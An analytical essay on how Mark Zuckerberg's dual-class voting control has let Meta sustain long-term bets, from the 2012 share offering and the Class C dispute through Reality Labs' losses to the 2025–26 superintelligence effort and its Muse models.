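# Zuckerberg's case that founder control lets Meta make long-term bets, from the 2012 share offering to superintelligence

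## 2012 to 2020: how Zuckerberg's control works and how it was justified

Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 and is still chairman and chief executive of the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. He owns roughly 13% of it and controls about 61% of the votes, according to *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote* (Libbey, 2026). Zuckerberg and Meta's board say this control lets the company make long, costly bets that ordinary shareholders would stop, first on virtual reality and now on superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. Critics answer that most of the money at risk belongs to other people, who cannot remove him if he is wrong.

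People who defend the arrangement tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The first is that control makes long-term bets possible, which the company's voting rules largely settle. The second is that the bets reward shareholders, which depends on what the money bought and what a less protected chief executive would have done with it. The third is that one person's control of a superintelligence effort is good for the public, which includes people who own no Meta shares but would also live with the result. *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock* (Shill, 2023) looks past the usual question of what the structure costs a company's own investors. Before Meta's superintelligence effort, though, the argument was mostly about the first two claims.

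### Ten votes a share

When Facebook first sold shares to the public in May 2012, it had two classes of stock, an arrangement usually called a dual-class structure. Class A shares, which the public could buy, carry one vote each, while Class B shares, which belonged to Zuckerberg, other insiders and early investors, carry ten. Both have the same claim on profits. Holders of Class B shares can convert them to Class A at any time, and the shares convert automatically when they change hands, except in some transfers for estate planning or charity. Axios' *King Mark's unshakeable reign* recounts how newspaper families used this structure for decades to keep control of their companies and how Google's founders brought it to Silicon Valley.

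A holder's voting power is the votes that holder can cast divided by all the votes there are. Suppose one person owns a fraction *e* of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one vote per share. Then

voting power = 10*e* / (10*e* + (1 − *e*))

The owner's share of the votes passes one half when 10*e* is larger than 1 − *e*, so any stake above 1/11 of the equity, or 9.1%, carries a majority. A 13% owner in this position would cast just under 60% of the votes, close to Zuckerberg's actual share.

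Other people also hold Class B shares, and when they sell, those shares convert to Class A, which raises the voting power of a founder who doesn't sell. In a company with 100 shares, the founder might hold 15 Class B shares, other insiders another 15, and the public 70 Class A shares. The founder would cast 150 of 370 votes, or 41%. If the other insiders sold all their shares, the total would drop to 235 votes, and the founder would have 64% without buying any shares.

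Zuckerberg already controlled 56.9% of the votes before the offering, Ogg (2012) reported. About half of those votes came from his own shares, which gave him 28.4%, and the rest came from agreements that let him vote other insiders' shares. Facebook and its existing shareholders then offered about 421 million Class A shares (Facebook, 2012). At $38 each, that came to roughly $16 billion, and Zuckerberg still had 56% of the votes afterwards, according to the Associated Press (2012).

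In a late draft of its prospectus, *Amendment No. 4 to Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), Facebook told buyers what Zuckerberg's voting majority lets him decide. He can determine the election of every director and the outcome of any vote on a merger or on selling substantially all the company's assets. He can therefore block a deal that other shareholders want or push through one that they oppose. Shareholders don't normally vote on a research budget or a data centre, so he influences those through the board. The company acknowledged that his job, together with his power to elect and replace directors, let him control its "management and major strategic investments". At an ordinary company, directors who lose patience with a long bet can dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders who lose patience can vote out the directors. Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares make long bets easier to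 sustain because they let him replace directors himself and prevent other shareholders from outvoting him.

Facebook also qualified as a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where it listed, so it did not need a majority of independent directors, a compensation committee or an independent process for nominating directors. Of the three, the board chose to do without the independent nominating process. Zuckerberg still owes shareholders a duty, as a director and officer, to act in good faith for their benefit, but he may vote his own shares in his own interest. If he dies, his shares pass to whomever he has named.

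### From the 2012 letter to the 2016 earnings call

In his four-page letter to investors in the same document, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook existed "to make the world more open and connected" and that profit was a means to that end: "we don't build services to make money; we make money to build better services." He already expected these priorities to create the most value for shareholders over the long term, but he gave no figures or dates that anyone could later hold him to. He also warned new investors to expect risk-taking, quoting a company saying, "The riskiest thing is to take no risks," and promised that the company would work as hard for them as for its earlier investors.

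Zuckerberg did not defend the voting structure in the letter. He never mentioned votes, share classes or his majority, and never argued that long-term work requires a founder whom nobody can remove. His method for building over the long term, the "Hacker Way", consisted of quick releases and small corrections, which is quite different from committing billions to a product a decade away. He also criticised concentrated power, hoping for governments that would answer to people directly instead of through "intermediaries controlled by a select few", and praised a culture where the best idea beats the person who manages the most people. Facebook disclosed the share classes elsewhere in the prospectus, prominently among the risk factors, where it warned that his control might hurt the price of Class A shares and would "limit or preclude" their owners' influence.

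Zuckerberg gave the reason publicly three years later, when Om Malik, founder of the technology news site Gigaom, asked him on Facebook whether Twitter's troubles came partly from Wall Street judging a hired chief executive differently from a strong founder. Zuckerberg replied that with control of a company "it is very difficult for investors to fire you", Fortune reported in July 2015. He argued that a founder with control can stop worrying about a couple of bad quarters and make the decisions he thinks are correct. In his view, a chief executive without control has to satisfy activist investors who press the board for quick results, and each compromise makes the mission harder to achieve.

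As an account of power this seems right to me-too-obvious to dispute, given the voting rules.

The reply does not establish whether a secure founder's judgment is correct, and an investor needs to know that before buying shares.

On an earnings call in April 2016, Zuckerberg defended his control of Facebook by citing past decisions. *Mark Zuckerberg Controls Facebook and He Intends to Keep It That Way* (Griffith, 2016) reports three examples. In 2006 Yahoo offered around $1 billion for Facebook, and without control Zuckerberg would probably have come under pressure to accept. In 2012 new shareholders pushed the company to make money from phones quickly, but his control let it improve the product first. The same year he spent $1 billion on Instagram, a photo-sharing app.

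These are good decisions, but they are weaker evidence for the voting structure than they seem. Zuckerberg turned Yahoo down before Facebook created its two share classes in 2009, so he did not yet have ten-vote stock. The Instagram purchase did draw scorn. Cyran and Cox (2012) thought that paying $1 billion for a 13-person startup suggested "a certain degree of panic", yet Instagram passed a billion monthly users in 2018. But Facebook signed the deal in April 2012, a month before the public offering, when there were no public shareholders to overrule.

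The move to mobile is the one example on the list that involves pressure from the stock market. In March 2012, 488 million of Facebook's 901 million monthly users were using its mobile products, which earned very little. By September the shares had fallen to less than half their offering price, and a chief executive with a weaker position might well have been in trouble. But mobile revenue grew quickly, reaching about 23% of Facebook's advertising revenue in the last quarter of 2012 and about 82% by early 2016. Control may have protected Zuckerberg from investor pressure for some months, which is much less than protecting him through a decade of losses.

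People often add WhatsApp, a messaging service, to the list, though Griffith does not report Zuckerberg citing it on the call. Facebook agreed in 2014 to pay about $19 billion for WhatsApp, which had two billion users by 2020. Facebook was still earning little from it then, so it had succeeded as a product but not yet clearly as an investment. Boards of companies with one vote per share also approve purchases of that size.

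### Protecting a vision, and for how long

Zuckerberg's reply to Malik closely resembles an argument Goshen and Hamdani make in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. They start with an entrepreneur who sincerely believes that a strategy will earn more than the market return. Carrying it out takes years and many decisions. When something goes wrong, investors have to judge whether the cause is bad luck, a temporary obstacle or an incompetent founder. They often can't tell, because they see less of the business than the founder does and because much of the founder's case may rest on conviction. Even with identical information, the two sides may disagree about the future. A contract written at the start cannot cover every such situation, so whoever has control decides whether the project continues.

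Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company, wanted cars on sale at once, and shut the firm down while he was still perfecting the design. Investors in his second company replaced him. He insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and succeeded. Goshen and Hamdani caution that the second company, renamed Cadillac, also did well after Ford left. The example shows why a founder values control, but not how often founders are right.

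Their theory also gives Facebook's structure only limited support. They weigh the founder's freedom against agency costs, the losses investors bear when the person running a business manages it badly or diverts value to himself. They rate dual-class companies high on both, and favour a structure in which the controller has a majority of the votes because he owns a correspondingly large part of the equity. He then has the same freedom but loses more money from his mistakes. At 13% ownership, $100 of wasted spending costs Zuckerberg $13 and everyone else $87. He still has an enormous fortune at stake, which is a real incentive, but the proportion matters if he also gets something from a project that other shareholders don't. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) describes that danger as a "costly, fanciful vision" that increases the founder's personal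 impact while exposing the company to too much risk. It also criticises the activist hedge funds on the other side, whose pay rewards them for taking large risks of their own.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, a 2017 summary of their argument for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept for the sake of argument that a founder's control may be worth having at the time of the offering, but question how long that lasts. They argue that the best person to lead a young company may not be the best one twenty years later, when the technology and the market have changed. Founders also tend to sell shares, which widens the gap between votes and ownership and raises agency costs. A founder has reason to keep the structure even after it becomes harmful, because he enjoys all the benefits of control and bears only part of the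 cost. Their example is Viacom, the media company that adopted two share classes in 1990 and left Sumner Redstone in full control with a small fraction of the equity.

They propose a sunset clause, a rule that would end the extra votes after ten or fifteen years unless unaffiliated shareholders agreed to extend them. At Facebook, shareholders would have voted on an extension in 2022 or 2027, counting from the 2012 offering. An obvious objection is that a fixed date is arbitrary, because it arrives whether or not the founder has sold most of his stock or lost his judgement.

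The evidence on company values fits parts of both arguments. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared American dual-class companies with similar single-class ones over the years after their offerings. The dual-class companies began with higher valuations on average but lost that premium within about a decade. Goshen and Hamdani cite a study by Stijn Claessens and colleagues (2002), which found that company value rises with the controller's share of the equity and falls as the gap between votes and equity grows. They also cite Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit (2006), who found that family ownership creates value for all shareholders only while the founder is still active as chief executive or chairman. Zuckerberg has the wide gap and is also the active founder, so the first finding suggests a lower value for Meta and the second a higher one. It is also hard to separate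 the effect of the dual-class structure from the quality of the companies that have it, because founders with an especially attractive business can bargain for ten-vote shares.

### The Class C plan of 2016

Investors who bought Facebook shares in the 2012 offering at least knew the terms. Goshen and Hamdani argue that investors need particular protection when a controller changes the governance structure after they have invested. Facebook proposed such a change in April 2016, when it planned to create non-voting Class C shares and give every shareholder two of them for each share they held.

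After the distribution, two thirds of Zuckerberg's economic stake would be in nonvoting stock, all of which he could sell or give away without losing any voting power. In the simple case above, the minimum holding needed for a majority of the votes would fall from 1/11 of the equity to 1/33, or about 3%.

Zuckerberg gave his reasons for the Class C shares in *Note from Mark Zuckerberg* (2016). He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had committed to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives through the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, and wanted to fund work in science and education soon instead of decades later. The Class C shares would let him fund this work and keep control of Facebook. He also argued, as he had not in the 2012 letter, that being founder-led had helped Facebook "resist the short term pressures that often hurt companies" and had created value for shareholders. He cited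 Instagram as a past result and listed AI, virtual reality and augmented reality among the investments to come.

The difficulty is that Zuckerberg's own plan to part with his shares threatened his control, and nothing in Facebook's business did. Other shareholders would be accepting a permanent change so that he could give the stock away and keep the power that came with it. In return, they would get the prospect of more years under his leadership.

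SEPTA (2016), the Philadelphia region's public transport authority and a Facebook shareholder, sued on 6 May on behalf of itself and other shareholders. It alleged that the directors had breached their duties by helping to entrench Zuckerberg "into perpetuity". Griffith had expected little protest from investors because Facebook had just reported revenue growth of 52%. Libbey reports that shareholders with no personal stake in the plan voted more than 70% of their shares against it. Zuckerberg's votes carried it anyway. Shareholders could admire his decisions and still object to giving him control with a third of the investment, so the vote does not show what they thought of his strategy.

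Google had earlier faced a very similar dispute over non-voting shares. In 2012, more than 85% of the Class A votes cast opposed them, but the founders' own votes carried the plan, and Google issued the stock in 2014 after settling a lawsuit. Facebook instead dropped its plan in September 2017, five days before trial, so no court ruled on whether it was fair. Zuckerberg said the share price had risen so much that, without the new shares, he could still pay for his philanthropy and keep voting control for another 20 years or more.

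## 2021 to 2024: the metaverse as the first large test

Most of the decisions Zuckerberg cited in 2016 either came before Facebook had public shareholders or paid off within a few years. The metaverse is a much better test of his argument. He presented it to investors as a ten-year project, and it lost more money each year. A shareholder publicly asked him to shrink it, and he had the votes to refuse.

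### What Zuckerberg predicted in 2021

Zuckerberg renamed the company Meta on 28 October 2021. In his *Founder's Letter, 2021*, he described the metaverse as an "embodied internet" that people would feel they were inside. They would enter it through virtual reality headsets, augmented reality glasses that add digital images to the real world, or ordinary phones and computers. He hoped that within ten years a billion people would use it and spend hundreds of billions of dollars there, and that millions would earn a living by making things for it.

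That puts the deadline in late 2031. Zuckerberg set no targets for the years in between, so an investor in 2024 could not easily tell whether the project was on schedule. Days before the renaming, he told investors not to expect a profit from the project "anytime in the near future", according to Blockworks' *Facebook CEO*, and Fortune (2021) noted that he gave no date for one. The company expected metaverse spending to reduce its 2021 profit by $10 billion.

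Zuckerberg did have a business reason for building the metaverse. Facebook and Instagram reach people through phones whose software other companies control, and he wrote that living under those companies' rules had "profoundly shaped" his views. Apple's new privacy rules had just made Meta's advertising less effective, so owning the next platform would be worth a great deal to the company. But he also planned to sell headsets at or below cost and charge developers low fees, so even a popular product might take years to repay shareholders. He repeated his 2012 line about making money to build better services and added that Meta had built its business to support "very large and long term investments", but, as in 2012, he did not mention the voting control that let him make them.

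### What Reality Labs has cost

Reality Labs is Meta's division for virtual reality, augmented reality and smart glasses. Meta (2022) reported the division's results separately for the first time, starting with 2019, when it lost $4.5 billion. The table adds Meta's later annual results, the half-year figures from Meta (2026), and the third-quarter figures from Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). The last column compares each loss with the operating profit of Meta's apps, which fund the division.

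| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating loss ($ billion) | Loss as share of the apps' operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.14 | 6.62 | 17% |
| 2021 | 2.27 | 10.19 | 18% |
| 2022 | 2.16 | 13.72 | 32% |
| 2023 | 1.90 | 16.12 | 26% |
| 2024 | 2.15 | 17.73 | 20% |
| 2025 | 2.21 | 19.19 | 19% |
| January to September 2026 | 1.28 | 12.78 | 19% |

In the latest quarter, July to September 2026, the division had revenue of $443 million and lost $4.13 billion.

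NorthStar Asset Management's *Shareholder Rebuttal to Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Opposition Statement* (2026), which urges investors to support one vote per share, puts Reality Labs' losses at approximately $19 billion for 2025 and more than $80 billion since 2020. Both figures are accurate. Meta (2026) reported a loss of $19.19 billion for 2025, and the losses from 2020 to 2025 add up to $83.6 billion. The second figure depends on including 2020, because the total for 2021 to 2025 is $77.0 billion. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) gives a total of nearly $88 billion by mid-2026, which matches a count that starts in the last quarter of 2020. Counting all of 2020, the losses had reached about $96 billion by the end of September 2026, against revenue of $13 billion.

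An operating loss can include useful investment, because companies generally have to deduct research spending from profit immediately, even if it leads to a valuable product ten years later. Meta also doesn't publish separate results for headsets and glasses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $96 billion went on virtual reality. The lack of sales growth is harder to excuse, since Reality Labs lost another $67 billion over the four years after 2021 and still sold slightly less in 2025 than in 2021.

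### The investor revolt of 2022

In February 2022 Meta reported the first fall in Facebook's daily users and said it would keep spending freely on the metaverse. Its shares lost about a third of their value in a week. Axios observed that other chief executives in such a position had resigned or at least faced a challenge from their boards or shareholders, whereas no outsider could buy control of Meta at any price without Zuckerberg's consent. Zuckerberg had made a similar point at a 2019 staff meeting, telling employees in a leaked recording that he would have been fired several times without voting control.

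Meta's operating profit fell by $17.8 billion in 2022, to $28.9 billion (Meta, 2023). Reality Labs accounts for only $3.5 billion of the fall. The rest came from the apps, where advertising revenue slipped, costs kept rising, and Meta booked $3.8 billion of restructuring charges. The metaverse was a fairly small cause of the fall in profit, but investors could see its cost in every quarterly report, and Meta could have cut that spending without affecting the apps, which made the money.

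On 24 October Brad Gerstner, head of the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Zuckerberg and the board. By then the shares had fallen more than 60% since the start of the year, Botros (2022) reported. Gerstner asked for three cuts, which The Deep Dive's *Activist Investor To Meta* sets out:

- Reduce spending on staff by at least 20%, which would return it to its mid-2021 level.
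- Reduce capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, from $30 billion a year to $25 billion or less.
- Limit metaverse investment to $5 billion a year, with clearer targets and measures of success.

He estimated that these changes would double free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) to $40 billion a year. He objected mainly to the amount Meta planned to spend on the metaverse. He thought investors might not have minded $1–2 billion a year, but Meta had announced $10–15 billion a year for a project that might take ten years to produce results. He called a total of more than $100 billion "super-sized and terrifying, even by Silicon Valley standards".

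Gerstner also wrote that Altimeter had "no demands". The firm had little power to enforce any. It owned about 0.1% of Meta, according to Tech Newsday's *Altimeter wants Meta to cut spending and jobs* (2022), and outside shareholders would have lost a vote even if they had all voted together.

Zuckerberg answered investors on an earnings call two days later. He asked for patience, said those who stayed would be rewarded, and kept to his plans for Reality Labs. The shares fell by almost a quarter the next day.

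### What Zuckerberg cut and what he kept

About two weeks after that call, Meta announced it would lay off roughly 11,000 people, about one in eight of its employees. In February 2023 Zuckerberg declared a "Year of Efficiency". Meta lowered its forecasts for that year from $94–100 billion to $89–95 billion for expenses and from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion for capital expenditure. It also said it had cancelled several data centre projects. The Block's *Meta's Zuckerberg calls AR 'a research problem'* (2023) reported that the shares jumped almost 20%. In March Zuckerberg announced about 10,000 more layoffs.

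Gerstner got roughly what he had asked for on staff and part of what he had asked for on capital expenditure, but nothing on the metaverse. Reality Labs lost $16.1 billion in 2023, more than three times his proposed limit and $2.4 billion more than the year before. The division lost some people in the layoffs, but it accounted for only $440 million of the $4.2 billion in restructuring charges. "Our priorities haven't changed since last year," Zuckerberg told investors in February, according to Fortune (2023).

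Investors probably did lead Zuckerberg to cut general costs, even though they couldn't outvote him. Meta pays its staff partly in shares, $12 billion worth in 2022, so a falling share price makes employees poorer and good ones harder to keep. Zuckerberg had also personally lost more than $70 billion since the renaming. Whether Altimeter's letter mattered is much less clear. He had reportedly already cut hiring plans by 30% in July because he expected a recession, and any chief executive whose revenue was shrinking while costs rose 23% would have looked for savings.

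Zuckerberg's control seems to have made the difference at Reality Labs. The drop in the share price and the shortage of profit put pressure on every part of the company, and he protected the part that investors most wanted him to shrink. If Gerstner's limit is treated as a limit on losses, Reality Labs would have lost roughly $19 billion under it between January 2023 and September 2026, compared with the $66 billion it actually lost. The $47 billion difference is probably too high an estimate of what control added, because a board free to overrule Zuckerberg might have rejected the limit or chosen something in between. It is also only an estimate of how much larger the bet became, since Gerstner's plan would still have left Meta spending billions a year on virtual and augmented reality.

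### Whether the recovery vindicates the bet

Zuckerberg had promised that patient shareholders would do very well, and his supporters can point to Meta's later share price as evidence. In 2025 the shares traded above $700, more than five times their price when Gerstner wrote his letter.

The apps earned that money, though. Meta's revenue grew 16% in 2023, Meta (2024) reported, and 22% in each of the next two years, nearly all of it from advertising. The apps' operating profit rose from $42.7 billion in 2022 to $102.5 billion in 2025, so Meta could more easily absorb the Reality Labs loss even as it grew by 40%. The jump in Meta's share price in February 2023 is hard to read as approval of the metaverse, because it came on the day Meta reported a $4.3 billion quarterly loss at Reality Labs along with lower spending forecasts, better results than analysts expected and a further $40 billion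 for share buybacks.

A more careful version of the argument is that control protected the chief executive, whatever the merits of the metaverse. It seems plausible that shareholders might have replaced Zuckerberg in late 2022 if they had been able to, and he went on to lead the recovery. But Gerstner wrote "We believe in this team" and wanted a change of budget, and part of the recovery came from the kind of cost cuts he had recommended.

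Smart glasses are better evidence for Reality Labs itself. Zuckerberg told the annual meeting in May 2026 that daily users of Meta's AI glasses had tripled in a year, according to Barchart (2026). He gave no total, and revenue from the glasses is still small. In the third quarter of 2026, growth in glasses revenue only partly made up for falling headset sales, and the division's revenue fell 6%. Augmented reality glasses were in the 2021 plan, so the smart glasses are not simply a lucky accident. But they are far from a billion people in a shared virtual world, and their sales would have to grow many times over to repay losses of this size.

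Meta's capital expenditure rose from $19.2 billion in 2021 to $32.0 billion in 2022, and some supporters say the computing capacity it bought in 2022 later proved useful for AI. Zuckerberg deserves some credit for buying that capacity when investors were complaining about costs, but it doesn't count as a benefit of the metaverse, because little of the spending was for the metaverse. Meta told investors in February 2022 that the planned increase reflected AI and machine learning for its apps, and that Reality Labs was "not a significant driver". A year later it reported that substantially all its capital expenditure supported the apps. Gerstner himself called the AI investment "clearly well timed", though he still wanted $5 billion a year less capital expenditure overall.

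### The critics' case

Critics object that Meta lost an enormous sum on a product few people wanted while nobody had the power to stop it. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* called Reality Labs a "scarring" misallocation of capital that made investors doubt Meta's spending on AI as well. Its analyst considered the shares undervalued, so the criticism did not come from someone hostile to the company.

NorthStar lists the Reality Labs losses beside "abrupt strategic reversals", including Meta's wider turn away from virtual reality and its March 2026 decision on Horizon Worlds, its virtual social world. It argues that this inconsistency raises doubts about whether anyone independent examines such large decisions.

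Some of this is unfair. A chief executive who abandons a failing project is doing what shareholders should want, so NorthStar can't easily criticize Zuckerberg for both the losses and the reversal. He also asked for ten years, which don't end until 2031. The stronger complaint is that outside shareholders had no intermediate targets and no directors whom Zuckerberg couldn't replace, so they had to wait for him to decide that virtual reality deserved less money. By then, the division had lost more than $80 billion.

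### The retreat from virtual reality

At the May 2026 meeting Zuckerberg still described Reality Labs as central to building the next computing platform, but most of its investment now went into wearables such as glasses. Meta would keep investing in virtual reality while making that business "more sustainable". He expected the division's losses in 2026 to be similar to 2025's and then shrink gradually, through cheaper supply chains, more sales, higher-margin products and more efficient operations.

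By October, Meta's forecast had improved slightly, with Reality Labs expected to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, according to Output Lag. The 2027 figure is still more than the division lost in 2022, when investors revolted, and three times what Gerstner proposed.

Zuckerberg also told investors that Meta would release new virtual reality devices only when it had "major breakthroughs". The company has announced no new model of the Quest, its main headset. Its next device, due in spring 2027, is a pair of 100-gram virtual reality glasses connected by cable to a separate computer. They will cost $1,299.99, although in 2021 he promised cheap hardware for as many people as possible. In IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：长期烧钱的Muse和Reality Labs终于盈利在望* (2026), he still says that virtual reality is the first step towards everyday glasses that blend the physical and digital worlds.

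Zuckerberg slowed down because he wanted to put "personal superintelligence" first, meaning superintelligence that serves each person's own goals. Four years after outside shareholders failed to move money out of virtual reality in 2022, he began to move it into superintelligence, a more expensive bet.

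## 2025 and 2026: the superintelligence effort, its spending and its results

Zuckerberg rebuilt Meta's AI work after a badly received release. On 5 April 2025 Meta published Llama 4, the latest in a series of language models that anyone could download. It advertised that one of the models, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Developers soon noticed that Meta had entered an experimental version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, that it had not released. The public version ranked around 32nd. Meta denied training its models on test questions. In May it reportedly postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved.

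The whole industry already believed in superintelligence by 2025, and Zuckerberg was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. His 2021 bet on the metaverse was different, because few other companies would have put $10 billion a year into it.

### Scale AI, the new lab and the pay offers

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, for a reported $14.3 billion. Scale confirmed a valuation of more than $29 billion, which fits that price. The stake carried no votes, so it did not give Meta control of Scale. As part of the deal, Alexandr Wang, Scale's 28-year-old co-founder and chief executive, moved to Meta with some of his staff and kept a seat on Scale's board.

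On 30 June Zuckerberg told employees that he was putting Meta's AI teams into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, would lead AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg also named 11 researchers he had hired, mostly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Most of the famous figures about their pay are unconfirmed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an obvious interest in the story, and Meta's technology chief told employees that he was exaggerating. Newspapers reported a package of about $250 million over four years for one young researcher and an offer of up to $1.5 billion over six years for another, which Meta called inaccurate. But Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, did confirm to investors in July that pay for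 technical staff would be the second-largest cause of cost growth in 2026, after infrastructure.

Meta's shareholders did not vote on any of this. A chief executive can reorganise departments, appoint a head of AI and recruit researchers on his own authority, within budgets and share plans that the board oversees. The $14.3 billion investment would normally go to the board, but it did not need shareholders' approval because Meta paid in cash and the amount was under 1% of its market value. A chief executive without special voting rights could have taken the same steps if the board supported him. Zuckerberg's votes mattered indirectly, because they let him replace any directors who opposed the plan.

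### The memo of July 2025

Zuckerberg set out his purpose on 30 July 2025 in a short memo, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had seen its AI systems start to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He gave no measurements and no specific date, saying only that the rest of the decade would probably decide which path the technology took. This made his forecast harder to check than his 2021 letter on the metaverse.

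He then argued that abundance would matter less than personal freedom. Everyone would have a superintelligence that knew them well and helped them pursue their own goals. People would spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting. Glasses that could see and hear what their owner sees and hears would become the main computing device, which gave Reality Labs a place in the new plan.

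Zuckerberg contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he wrote, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, leaving humanity to live on "a dole of its output". The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI and Anthropic also offer assistants to individuals, and Meta is also building agents for businesses. Barchart reported from the May 2026 annual meeting that Zuckerberg hopes to earn a portion of each sale from these agents. People would choose what to ask of a personal superintelligence, but Meta would train it, run it and decide what it refuses to do. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, asked why the pitch felt so underwhelming compared with the money being spent.

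Zuckerberg wrote very little about safety. He said superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", and Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He named no test that a model would have to pass before release. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, saw a possible retreat from the essay he had published a year earlier, which called open-source AI the path forward. Meta has since kept its strongest models closed. Closed models are harder for outsiders to misuse, but they leave more power with Meta, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to put superintelligence in people's hands.

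Zuckerberg wrote nothing about governance, including the board, shareholders, his voting majority, and who could overrule him if he and his safety staff disagreed over a dangerous model. He argued that the public would benefit if everyone had superintelligence, but gave no reason why one person should control the company that supplies it.

### Two ways to be wrong

In September 2025 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate for Meta, but that he saw a higher risk in preparing too slowly. If superintelligence arrived in three years and Meta had prepared for five, he said, it would be badly placed for what he considered the most important new technology in history. On an earnings call in October he added that spare computing capacity would not be a total loss, because Meta could use it to improve its apps and advertising, and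 could slow construction until it needed more.

His reasoning compares two errors. Let *W* be the money Meta wastes if it builds early and superintelligence comes late. Let *L* be what Meta loses if superintelligence comes early and Meta isn't ready, and *p* the probability that it comes early. Building early is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

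If *W* is $200 billion and *L* is $1 trillion, a probability above 17% is enough. If Meta can reuse half of the spare capacity, *W* falls to $100 billion and the threshold to 9%. So Zuckerberg doesn't need to be confident about superintelligence for the argument to work, provided being late would be that expensive.

Heavy spending does not guarantee that Meta will be among the leaders. It had already spent tens of billions of dollars on computing capacity when it released Llama 4, which did not put it there. If heavy spending has only a one-in-three chance of putting Meta in a strong position, the 17% threshold applies to the chance that superintelligence both comes early and the spending works. Early arrival would then have to be at least 50% likely.

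The size of *L* also differs between shareholders. An index fund that owns Meta usually owns Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet too, so gains at those rivals would offset part of its loss on Meta. Zuckerberg would not have that offset, and he might also lose his place among the people who shape the technology. If Meta wasted $200 billion, other shareholders would bear about $174 billion of it. The comparison leaves out people who own no Meta shares, although they have a great deal at stake if companies that hurry take less care over safety.

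### Investors' doubts and the upheaval at the lab

In October 2025, Meta raised its forecast for that year's capital expenditure to $70–72 billion, and Li said the increase in 2026 would be "notably larger", PPC Land reported. The shares fell 11% the next day, even though Meta (2025) had just reported revenue growth of 26%. A one-off tax charge of almost $16 billion had cut the quarter's net profit, but it did not involve cash, so the spending forecast is the likelier cause of the fall. Analysts at the investment bank Oppenheimer downgraded the shares and compared the spending on superintelligence, whose revenue was unknown, to Meta's metaverse spending in 2021 and 2022.

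Other analysts thought the money was well spent. Newsday quoted one who called the spending "absolutely massive" but took the revenue growth as proof that AI was improving Meta's advertising. Morningstar kept its fair value estimate at $850 a share and argued that Meta needs its own models because running another company's at Meta's scale would cost too much. That is a good reason to build competent models, but a much weaker one for trying to be first to superintelligence.

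Zuckerberg did not scale back the plan. Analysts at the time expected Meta's capital expenditure in 2026 to be about $97 billion, according to Newsday, and Meta now plans to spend $135–145 billion.

In August 2025 Meta split the lab into four groups, and several recruits left within weeks, including two who went back to OpenAI. In October it cut about 600 jobs there but spared the small team under Wang that was building the most advanced models. LeCun, who had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, announced in November that he was leaving to start a company, a few weeks after Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta already had "the highest talent density in the industry". Researchers in this field change jobs often, so the departures are only weak evidence against Zuckerberg's plan, and the lab's models are a better test of it.

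### The Muse models

The lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* described it as the first step in a series of larger models. By July, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, counted Meta among four developers that had come within single digits of the leading model since early June. Muse Spark 1.1 was behind on programming, scoring 69 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, against 80 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 77 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76 for Grok 4.5. It was far cheaper to run, at $0.26 a task compared with $2.75 for Fable 5.

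Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, together with a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that the stronger version scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's general index. That equalled Claude Sonnet 5.5 and beat GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Both Muse Wonder models are proprietary, and Meta offers Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers of its coding service.

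Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) gives some support to the case for spending on computing power. Meta trained the models at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of electricity. It then compared Muse Wonder Full with the smaller Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in the last stage of training and on tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full scored higher on the untargeted tasks than one would predict from its score on the targeted ones and the smaller model's results on both. Meta's explanation is that a larger base model is better at applying what it learns to new tasks. If that continues to hold, a company can't make up for a small base model just by training it on more examples of what customers want.

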